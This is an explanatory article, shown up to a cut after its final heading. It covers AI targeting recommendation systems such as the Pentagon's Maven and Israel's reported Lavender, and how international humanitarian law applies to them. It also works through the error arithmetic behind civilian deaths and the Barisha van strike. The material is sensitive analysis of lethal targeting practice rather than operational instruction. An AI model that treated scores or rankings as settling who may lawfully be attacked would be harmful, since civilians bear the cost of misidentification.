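# What Operators Overlook When AI Recommends Targets: Legal and Strategic Consequences

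## What does an AI targeting recommendation contain, and what is left for a person to decide?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and advise a human decision-maker. Armed forces use such systems to manage supplies, forecast conflicts and run war games, and some also use them to work out whom or what to attack. When used this way, the system produces a targeting recommendation, which proposes a person, object or place to attack, often with a score, a location or a suggested weapon. Operators, meaning everyone from junior analysts to commanding generals, review the recommendation, pass it on, and approve or reject it. The United States has relied on such software in its 2026 war against Iran. Israel has done so in Gaza, where press reports describe a system called Lavender that marked people and another called the Gospel that marked buildings.

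Computers advised commanders long before AI began recommending targets. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) describe older tools that followed fixed rules. For example, a program calculated an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gave the same answer for the same inputs. The newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. They also question the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role in the decision, when in many cases, they argue, the software appears to weaken that role.

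### Advice and autonomous attack

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. A decision-support system can help identify and select targets, but it does not attack them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) locates the practical difference in how a mistake leads to harm. If the software wrongly marks a civilian as a combatant (a false positive), an autonomous weapon attacks that civilian unless something intervenes. A recommendation with the same error injures nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons are therefore mostly limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of use, while safeguards for decision-support systems depend heavily on whether the operator can challenge, correct or ignore the recommendations.

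The same weapon can be an advisory system or an autonomous one, depending on its setting and the day's orders. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire at a detected target, and an automatic mode, in which no one does. The distinction can also blur if operators come to approve whatever appears in front of them through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that advisory software now reaches into the identification, selection and nomination of targets, and that it may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal weight.

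Regulation has lagged behind AI targeting recommendations. Governments have spent years in Geneva discussing autonomous weapons and far less time on software that advises. The CNN reporter Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

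### The Maven Smart System in 2026

The best-documented advisory system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by labelling objects in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior US officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Another official at the same event said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. NATO also has the system, and Poland signed a contract for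 it in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

Maven's main task is to combine scattered information into one picture. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* puts the number of data inputs at more than 150. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports 179 sources in 2024 at Central Command, the headquarters that runs US operations in the Middle East, and adds that the number has since grown. The inputs include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts once collected these from separate terminals, sometimes on paper. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

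A yellow box on the screen marks an object that an image-recognition model has detected. The operator selects it, and the software lists the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, ranked and compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. Pentagon staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this.

For most of its recent history, Maven also used Claude, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) from the American company Anthropic. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, describes how staff organised imagery in Maven and then fed it to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A senior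 commander may therefore read a page that a model helped to write and never see the images behind it. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. It also cites a Guardian report that the system recommended weapons, taking account of stockpiles and past performance, and evaluated the legal grounds for a strike.

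Claude's part in Maven has ended, though accounts differ on when. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude, but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that it was still using Claude in operations against Iran the week before. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude and had to rebuild parts of the software, which helps explain why a quick exit would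 have been hard. Michael named OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok among the models Maven's operators now have.

AI has made preparing a list of proposed targets much faster. Staff once took hours, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the strike on a school at Minab told the Los Angeles Times. CSIS cites an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000 staff. It concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. The assessment is weak support for that conclusion because it compares output and headcount, and a cell of 20 could match the old pace while making more or fewer wrong identifications.

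### One recommendation in the targeting cycle

Armed forces use such software within a targeting cycle, a process that runs from setting aims, through choosing and checking targets, to carrying out the strike and assessing it. The American version, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases, some of which can overlap. An invented case shows who contributes what. The United States is at war with a coastal state that has been firing missiles at merchant ships, and there is a long warehouse in one of that state's port towns.

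The cycle begins before any software has marked the warehouse. In phase one, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services taking part, sets objectives under guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense. Here the objective is to reopen the shipping lane. The commander also sets priorities among types of target, decides who may validate them, and approves the measures staff will later use to judge whether the strikes worked. In 2025, Blanchard and Bruun thought meaningful AI support for this phase was still more aspiration than reality.

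The recommendation appears in phase two, target development. Satellite images show lorries with long covered loads. Intercepted radio traffic mentions the port. A six-year-old database entry lists the building as a naval store. The software combines these and draws a box round the building's roof, with a label ("anti-ship missile storage"), a score of 0.87, coordinates, and a rank of 14th out of 60.

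The analyst now has to work out what the building does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish a target's physical characteristics, such as shape, location and heat, from its functional ones, which they call "often difficult to discern". The lorries are physical evidence, but the analyst can only infer that they carry missiles and that missiles are in the warehouse this week. The long loads could also be drainage pipes. The analyst checks the date of each input, looks for other explanations, and asks how much the building matters to the enemy's missile force. If four other stores supply the same launchers, losing this one may change little.

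Two easily confused reviews follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, the intelligence agencies check whether staff have understood a target's function and how uncertain that understanding is. Vetting is optional, and the doctrine reserves it for targets that have a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use as well as a military one, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. A doubtful answer does not restrict the commander's authority to attack. Validation checks that a target meets the commander's objectives and guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when force is allowed). A board or similar body normally carries it out. The military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement, and in this case would want to know who else uses the warehouse and what stands next to it. Staff also keep a no-strike list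 of protected places such as hospitals and schools, but the list protects a building only if someone has added it.

In phase three, capabilities analysis, staff match the warehouse with weapons and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. Maven's ranking of aircraft belongs here. Under the doctrine, staff should also consider more distant effects, including diplomatic consequences. In phase four, the commander makes a decision and forces are assigned. If a strike carries a high risk of civilian harm or political trouble, the decision may go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In phase five, the unit that will carry out the attack does its own detailed planning. This is the last chance to notice that the lorries have gone or that a market has opened in the yard. In phase six, combat assessment, staff compare the result with the objective. A satellite can show within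 hours that the roof has collapsed, but it may take weeks or months to establish whether merchant ships are sailing again.

Staff have less time for all of this when a target is fleeting. If a missile launcher turns up unexpectedly, for example, they use what the doctrine calls dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24-hour period. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may have less detail about such a target when they attack it.

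### The rules the lawyer applies

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is fought, sets the standards for these checks. Its fullest statement on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of its rules matter most.

The principle of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, limits attacks to combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. The warehouse may no longer meet that test, even if it did six years ago.

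Under Article 50(1), an attacker must presume that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If it is doubtful whether the enemy is using them for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It therefore permits some civilian deaths. Because the rule depends on the harm and advantage expected before the attack, the actual death toll does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

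The precautions in Article 57 are duties of conduct. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

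The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Much of it still binds them as customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as a legal duty. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that distinction, proportionality and the main precautions bind all parties, in wars between states and in civil wars. The United States disputed parts of the study's method, but it accepts those three rules in substance. The presumption in case of doubt is less settled. For years the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained one. A July 2023 revision instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. That comes close to the treaty, though neither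 text specifies how much doubt should prevent an attack.

### Three separate questions

At best, the label and score on the warehouse show whether it has been identified correctly. They don't show whether attacking it is lawful or whether the attack would serve the political aim of the war. An attack can meet any one of these three conditions without meeting the others.

Even if the warehouse does hold missiles, the attack is unlawful when the only bomb available would bring down the block of flats next door and the expected deaths there would be excessive relative to the advantage of destroying one store among five. If the warehouse turns out to hold drainage pipes, the attack may still have been lawful, provided that the staff did everything feasible to verify the target and the information they could reasonably obtain pointed to missiles. An attack can also be politically foolish when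 the identification is right and the lawyer has no objection, and the protocol does not forbid a lawful attack for that reason. For example, the port may also handle the grain imports of a neighbouring state that is trying to broker a ceasefire, and the strike may end that state's mediation.

If newspaper reports about Maven are right, newer software can attach a priority and a legal assessment to a recommendation, but these don't fully answer the three questions. A priority ranking can reflect the guidance the commander issued in phase one, and if that guidance suits the war's aim badly, so will the ranking. A legal assessment by software can be useful for mechanical checks, such as whether the building is on the no-strike list or whether the casualty estimate exceeds a ceiling in the rules of engagement. Proportionality is harder because someone has to decide what the military advantage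 is worth, which no sensor can measure. Whatever the software provides, the duties in Article 57 fall on the people who plan or decide on the attack.

Official assurances mostly concern who decides. In the hearing that Lyngaas reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports a similar assurance from Palantir that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Both statements can be true even when an operator checks only whether the label is plausible.

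The analyst is clearly responsible for identifying the target, and the lawyer and the commander share the question of whether striking it is lawful. Whether the strike serves the war's aim is more likely to go unchecked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want every target tied "logically and causally" to objectives at all levels, and they warn against "simply servicing a list of targets". But the commander sets those objectives in phase one, and staff test the results in phase six, perhaps months after the strike. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut list-making from hours to minutes, and according to the Los Angeles Times that work included assessing how proposed targets fitted the operation's objectives. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the senior commander must judge whether those objectives still suit the political aim, but on most days they will not be reviewing individual targets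 such as the warehouse.

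## Does a high target score mean that a person may lawfully be attacked?

A high score means that a person's data resemble those of people whom analysts already count as fighters. That may be a good reason to look at him more closely, but it does not make him a lawful target. International humanitarian law permits an attack on him only if he belongs to a fighting force or is taking part in the fighting, and his phone records and movements are only indirect evidence of either. Even software with a low error rate can put thousands of civilians on a list when it scans a whole population.

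### Whom the law allows an attacker to target

Members of a state's armed forces are combatants. The enemy may attack them at almost any time, including when they are asleep or unarmed. Exceptions include medical and religious personnel, prisoners, and people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a test for direct participation in its 2009 guidance. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be meant to help one side at the other's expense. A man who drives shells to a mortar crew in action meets the test, but a baker who sells the crew bread does not. The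 driver regains his protection once he has gone home, although a court may still try him for what he did.

People in armed groups such as Hamas's military wing are harder to classify. Under the 2009 guidance, a person counts as a member only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role in the group is to take a direct part in hostilities. The group's recruiters, bookkeepers and cooks remain civilians. The United States takes a wider view, in which belonging to the group can be enough. The Israeli military also takes a wider view. IDF (2024), its public statement on data tools in intelligence work, lists members of an organised armed group as lawful targets without mentioning a fighting role.

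Someone therefore has to decide which class of people the software should look for before it starts searching. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls this step legal qualification and separates it from classification, the sorting of individuals into the class. A mistake in legal qualification carries through to every later step. Even if a program found every bookkeeper in an armed group without error, the Red Cross would still regard everyone on its list as a civilian.

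### What calls and movements can reveal

The software could in principle look for the fact that makes a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. More often it has to rely on what Wolf calls proxy features, which only tend to accompany that fact. A uniform is also a proxy feature. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and the uniform is very good evidence that they do.

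Fighters in Gaza mostly do not wear uniforms, so software has to combine many weak clues. In an illustration by Wolf, a person with all ten features on a list has a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter, while for a person with nine the probability may be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which feature is missing. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gives examples of such clues from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

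Each of these has innocent explanations, which become more common in war. Families who flee bombing change address repeatedly. They lose phones, lend them and buy used ones. A doctor, a journalist or a fighter's sister may call the same numbers as the fighter's comrades. Software trained on peacetime records could therefore lose accuracy just as the army begins to rely on it.

Timing causes another difficulty. A score may draw on months of records, but a civilian who joins in the fighting loses protection only while he takes part. A man who left an armed group last year may still have the contacts and habits of a member.

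The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a disabled civilian who walks differently or uses an assistive device. Software that analyzes how people move may mistake him for a threat because its training data contained few people like him. An operator who sees the warning may then judge his legal status differently, especially if the warning fits what the operator already expected, even though the system does not assign legal status.

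### How a good classifier produces a bad list

The following figures are invented. A territory has 500,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 470,000 are civilians. The software finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians as fighters.

The list contains 27,000 fighters (90 per cent of 30,000) and 9,400 civilians (2 per cent of 470,000), so 26 per cent of the 36,400 people on it are civilians. Their share is this high despite the low error rate among civilians because there are nearly 16 civilians for every fighter.

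This software finds 90 per cent of the fighters, but only 74 per cent of the people on its list are fighters. A commander who hears that it is "90 per cent accurate" could easily conclude that nine in ten people on the list are fighters. The software also sorts 97.5 per cent of all 500,000 adults correctly. That figure is the highest of the three but the least useful, since a program that flagged nobody would score 94 per cent.

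The share of civilians on the list also depends on where the army uses the software. In a region with the same number of adults but only 5,000 fighters, the same program, with the same error rates, would list 4,500 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so more than two-thirds of the list would be wrong.

Staff can reduce the share of civilians on the list by raising the score required for inclusion, but they then miss more fighters. The table adds two invented settings for the original territory. The strict setting flags 60 per cent of fighters and 0.3 per cent of civilians, and the loose one flags 97 per cent of fighters and 6 per cent of civilians.

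| Threshold | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share of list that is wrong | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18,000 | 1,410 | 7% | 12,000 |
| Middle | 27,000 | 9,400 | 26% | 3,000 |
| Loose | 29,100 | 28,200 | 49% | 900 |

Going from the middle setting to the loose one adds 2,100 fighters and 18,800 civilians to the list, or about nine civilians for each extra fighter. The middle setting already lists the fighters who most resemble the training examples, and the loose one adds people from a part of the population where almost everyone is a civilian. Wolf writes that a commander has to quantify and balance this trade-off. Whoever chooses the threshold, even a technician changing a setting, is therefore deciding how many civilians to put at risk to find one more fighter.

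The number of civilians killed could be much lower than the number of errors on the list, because analysts may remove names and the army may never locate some of the people. The size of the difference depends on whether anyone examines the names individually.

### How much doubt the law allows

Additional Protocol I does not specify how much doubt triggers its presumption that a person is a civilian. States have not read the rule as covering even the slightest doubt. Under that reading, an army could hardly ever attack an enemy that fights without uniforms. When ratifying the protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

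In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the target was a combatant. Israel's Supreme Court was more demanding in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings. It required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of a civilian accused of taking part in hostilities, and it placed a heavy burden of proof on the army. Because attackers cannot meet the standard of a criminal trial, the Red Cross guidance calls for as much certainty as they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances.

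None of these standards specifies a percentage, and lawyers disagree about whether one would help. Wolf thinks that armed forces need numbers and that the first precaution with such software is to measure its false positives, because otherwise a commander cannot tell whether it separates fighters from civilians well enough to use at all. If the error rate is extremely high and operators do not correct the errors, the attacks may be indiscriminate, which the law forbids outright. But Wolf does not say what probability is enough to treat someone as a target.

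Numbers also make a standard easier to inspect. One officer may call a belief "reasonable" at 60 per cent confidence and another only at 95 per cent, and nobody can tell which from the word. If the threshold is written down as a number, lawyers can dispute it before an attack.

The Lieber Institute article is more sceptical and warns that users may overlook how much a system's probabilistic logic differs from the way people reason about legal rules. Unless someone has tested the scores against known cases, a man's score of 90 is only a position on a scale and need not mean a 90 per cent chance of anything. Even if it does, the figure describes everyone with that score. An officer cannot learn from it whether this particular man is using his brother's old phone, though an analyst might be able to find that out in an hour.

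How much doubt is tolerable also depends on the situation. A soldier who sees someone raise what looks like a rifle has a second or two to decide. An officer planning to bomb a man asleep at home can usually wait for more evidence, so a level of confidence that excuses the soldier may not excuse the officer.

A score or error rate is therefore more useful for ruling out an attack than for permitting one. If staff know that a quarter of a list is wrong, they have a reason to doubt every name on it that no other evidence supports. If the error rate were one in a thousand, the case for requiring other evidence would be weaker, and reasonable lawyers could disagree. The error rates that have become public are much higher.

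### Lavender

The most detailed account of an army scoring people for attack comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the army's Lavender system learned the features of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and then gave almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. At its peak, they said, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

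Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found that it was right about the person's link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, making sure it was a man. The groups' military wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Other software then tracked the marked men to their homes.

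This kind of check removes few errors. Suppose that half of the 9,400 wrongly flagged civilians in the invented territory were women. Removing them would leave 4,700 civilian men, who would make up 15 per cent of the shortened list. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since software trained on male fighters would already give most women a low score.

The officers said Lavender tended to mistakenly flag police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. B. said that the wrong man could die because a militant had given his phone to a son or an older brother. All of these errors come from proxy features, and a voice check would miss them all if the person was male.

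If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, that would be 3,700 people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the military reportedly treated this rate as tolerable, and finds no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. But the 10 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because the sample reflects the threshold in force when staff drew it, and B. said that they attacked people with lower scores on days when they ran out of targets. As the table shows, lowering the threshold can add far more civilians than fighters.

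It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine refers in one place to affiliation with Hamas and in another to membership of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so the first group would include many civil servants who were not in the military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some of the software's mistakes as correct.

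Some of the officers defended the system. One said investigating a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but testing that would require the error rate of human analysts assessing the same people, which the officers did not supply.

### Israel's reply and the later evidence

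The Israeli military denies the central claims. In an April 2024 statement to The Guardian, which Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes, it said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to the IDF's longer account, which it last updated in October 2026, a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it before an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also states there that a person's presence in Lavender cannot by itself justify treating him as a target.

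The accounts differ partly because the military describes what its rules require, while the officers described what their units did in the first weeks of the war. Both could be accurate if the units ignored the rules. But the military also calls the press claims completely false, so the two sides disagree about the facts too. The military's statement includes no error rate, no results from the reported sample and no figures on how long analysts spend on each name.

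+972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture that provides evidence independent of the anonymous officers. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified only as "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He said that the army first used it in May 2021. He did not call it Lavender, and he insisted that people make the decisions. Still, a system that ranks people in this way is more than a database, and his description matches the officers' account of how the scoring works. It does not show whether their account of the 20-second checks is true.

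Later reporting has added to both sides. In a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, carried by the NZ Herald, an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation from the military's data systems. The military told the Post that the tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the same investigation, described an internal audit which found that the software used to analyze intercepted conversations could not reliably tell when Hamas members were using the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

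In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* presented 24 anonymous Israeli insiders, some of whom again described Lavender as a way to choose people to attack. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports the military's objection that nobody can verify who the insiders are or whether they served. The film adds many more witnesses, but it is not fully independent of the 2024 article, because one of its two directors, Yuval Abraham, wrote that article.

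In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, a military source said that the film's witnesses knew only the first of five stages, the intelligence work. The later stages are planning, legal review, a commander's approval and a final check of current information. Those stages could catch a wrongly marked man if someone checked again who he was. The source said that legal advisers do review the intelligence. Outside evidence is thinnest on how closely they did so in late 2023, when the air force was hitting targets at a very high rate.

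Weak evidence can also put people on a target list without any software. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays testimony that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz gathered from former intelligence personnel. One of them recalled that reservists in the Targeting Directorate with no intelligence background looked for minor figures, and that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook became a target. A Facebook post is also a proxy feature, and a poor one, because a person can support a group without fighting for it.

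The evidence makes it likely that Israel used software to rank people in Gaza by how closely they resembled militants. The claims about the 90 per cent sample and the 20-second checks come mainly from anonymous insiders, and the military disputes those claims. Neither the insiders nor the military claim that a score alone makes an attack lawful.

### Recognising objects, and the van at Barisha

Much military software does the simpler task of recognising objects in images. Published results for that task are modest and several years old. Military Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. In 2021 an Air Force general said that an experimental targeting program was right about 25 per cent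 of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. He said the cause was unsuitable training data.

Those results are a poor guide to the models that Maven runs in late 2026, but the Air Force test still shows that a program can assign high confidence scores and be wrong most of the time. Even better recognition of an object would not establish the legal status of the people inside it, as a 2019 strike in Syria illustrates.

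On the night of 26 October, US special forces raided the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. During the raid, US aircraft fired on a van on a nearby road. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand, and his left was severely injured. He said that the three worked as labourers at an olive press and that the cousins were driving him home.

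*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's image recognition detected a van that US personnel had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The information about Maven comes from a 2026 book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. NPR's earlier investigation, *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), does not include it. That investigation drew on a redacted Pentagon report from June 2020, in which troops watched the van approach an intersection where they had just fought, so Maven's exact contribution remains uncertain.

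If the software did find the van, it correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but the inference that the occupants were hostile led to the deaths. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards US forces. The Pentagon report relied on the men's failure to heed warning shots. According to NPR, those shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. US forces had also fired near the village earlier to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said that he and his friends saw no such warning.

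The other evidence against the men weakened under examination. A pilot had taken a second explosion as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the report could not establish what the explosion was. An early claim that someone had fired from the van was also wrong, as a US official acknowledged in a 2020 email. An aid group that represents Barakat has receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the strike. The receipts fit his account but do not prove what he was doing that night.

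The Pentagon nevertheless rejected the claim of civilian harm as not credible and described the men as "unlawful enemy belligerents". Its investigators apparently never contacted Barakat. An analyst who worked on the report recommended adding a top-secret annex with the evidence for calling the men belligerents, if any existed. Central Command later told NPR that it had no record of such an annex.

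Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the report focused on whether the troops had acted reasonably with the information they had, and did not properly examine whether they had made a mistake. The Pentagon could have accepted that the three men were civilians and still argued that the troops had reasonably believed they were combatants and that the strike was lawful. By insisting that the men were combatants, it gave up the chance to record the case as a misidentification and learn from it. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but, according to Shabibi, never released the results.

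## What must be checked before an attack, and what was missed at Minab?

The US forces that destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026 had planned their attack in advance, against a building that had stood there for years. The law expects far more checking in such a case than it did at Barisha, where US forces had seconds to judge a moving van. Leaked accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry suggest that American staff had several chances to discover that the target was a school. They missed these chances largely because one reviewer after another relied on the same outdated record.

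### Where errors enter

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I states the duty to verify as a single obligation. Wolf divides it into the stages at which someone can mistake a civilian or a civilian object for a target. The first is legal qualification, which means deciding what counts as a lawful target. This decision may concern one bridge or a whole class, such as every naval base. The armed force then chooses how to sort people or objects into the class. Soldiers can do it on the spot, analysts can do it from files, or software can propose answers for a person to confirm. Next, someone picks the features to sort by, such as a uniform, a pattern of phone calls or a label in a database. The classification itself follows, when the software makes a proposal and the operator accepts or rejects it. Finally, someone must locate the target and confirm that the person or building found there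 is the one on the list.

Soldiers who meet an enemy face to face usually need only to classify him as an enemy by his uniform or to identify him as a particular man they have orders to find. An army that works from stored data often needs to do both, and each step can go wrong. Even if Lavender correctly classified a man as an enemy, for example, the software that reportedly tracked him home could lead the air force to a house where someone else was using his phone.

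Legal commentaries tend to illustrate the duty with questions about whether a target qualifies as a military objective, such as whether a bridge serves the enemy's army. Wolf argues that the duty must cover every stage of an attack, and his example is persuasive. Staff gather careful evidence that a factory is a military objective, but to protect the pilots, the commander orders them to bomb from a great height, where they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories. If the duty did not cover that last step, careless identification could undo the earlier work.

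Wolf also cites a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war-crimes tribunal's prosecutor. In the committee's view, a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets. On this reading, the duty covers how information reaches the operator as well as what the operator does with it.

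### What counts as feasible

The law requires only feasible checks, not every check that is physically possible. States usually interpret "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Under Wolf's test, a precaution is feasible if the civilian harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs its military disadvantages, which may be delay, extra staff, more danger to the attacker's own troops or the escape of real targets.

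Few rules of war make allowance for cost. A state cannot argue that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects is too expensive to obey. It may skip a particular check under the duty to verify targets because of the expense, but the attack must still satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality.

Suppose that a slower calculation would halve the number of false positives on a list of 1,000 proposed targets. It would remove 100 errors if 20% of the entries are wrong, but only five if 1% are, so the law might require the delay only in the first case. The severity of the errors matters as well as their number, since wrongly listing five schools is much worse than wrongly listing five sheds. There is also no common unit for comparing harm to civilians with the military disadvantage of waiting, and the side that bears that disadvantage makes the comparison. An armed force that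 has never measured its error rate can hardly make it, because it doesn't know how many errors the delay would remove.

An operator can catch a false positive in two ways, both of which take time for every target. One is a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at the proposal and some of the data behind it and judges whether the proposal seems right. The other is to check the target for a feature that the software has not used, as Israeli officers reportedly did when they checked that Lavender's targets were men.

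Other precautions are beyond the operator's control. By the time a recommendation appears, other people have decided whether to use software for the task, what data to give it and how high to set the threshold. Wolf describes software trained in a place where the fighters mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. If the army moves it to a region where the civilians belong to the same ethnic group as those fighters, it may wrongly mark many civilians as fighters. An operator may reject some of these recommendations but cannot retrain the software.

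With buildings, much depends on keeping records current. Someone has to schedule the next review of each site, make sure an analyst's correction reaches the database that targeting staff use, and decide whether an old entry should block a strike or only produce a warning.

### The school and its record

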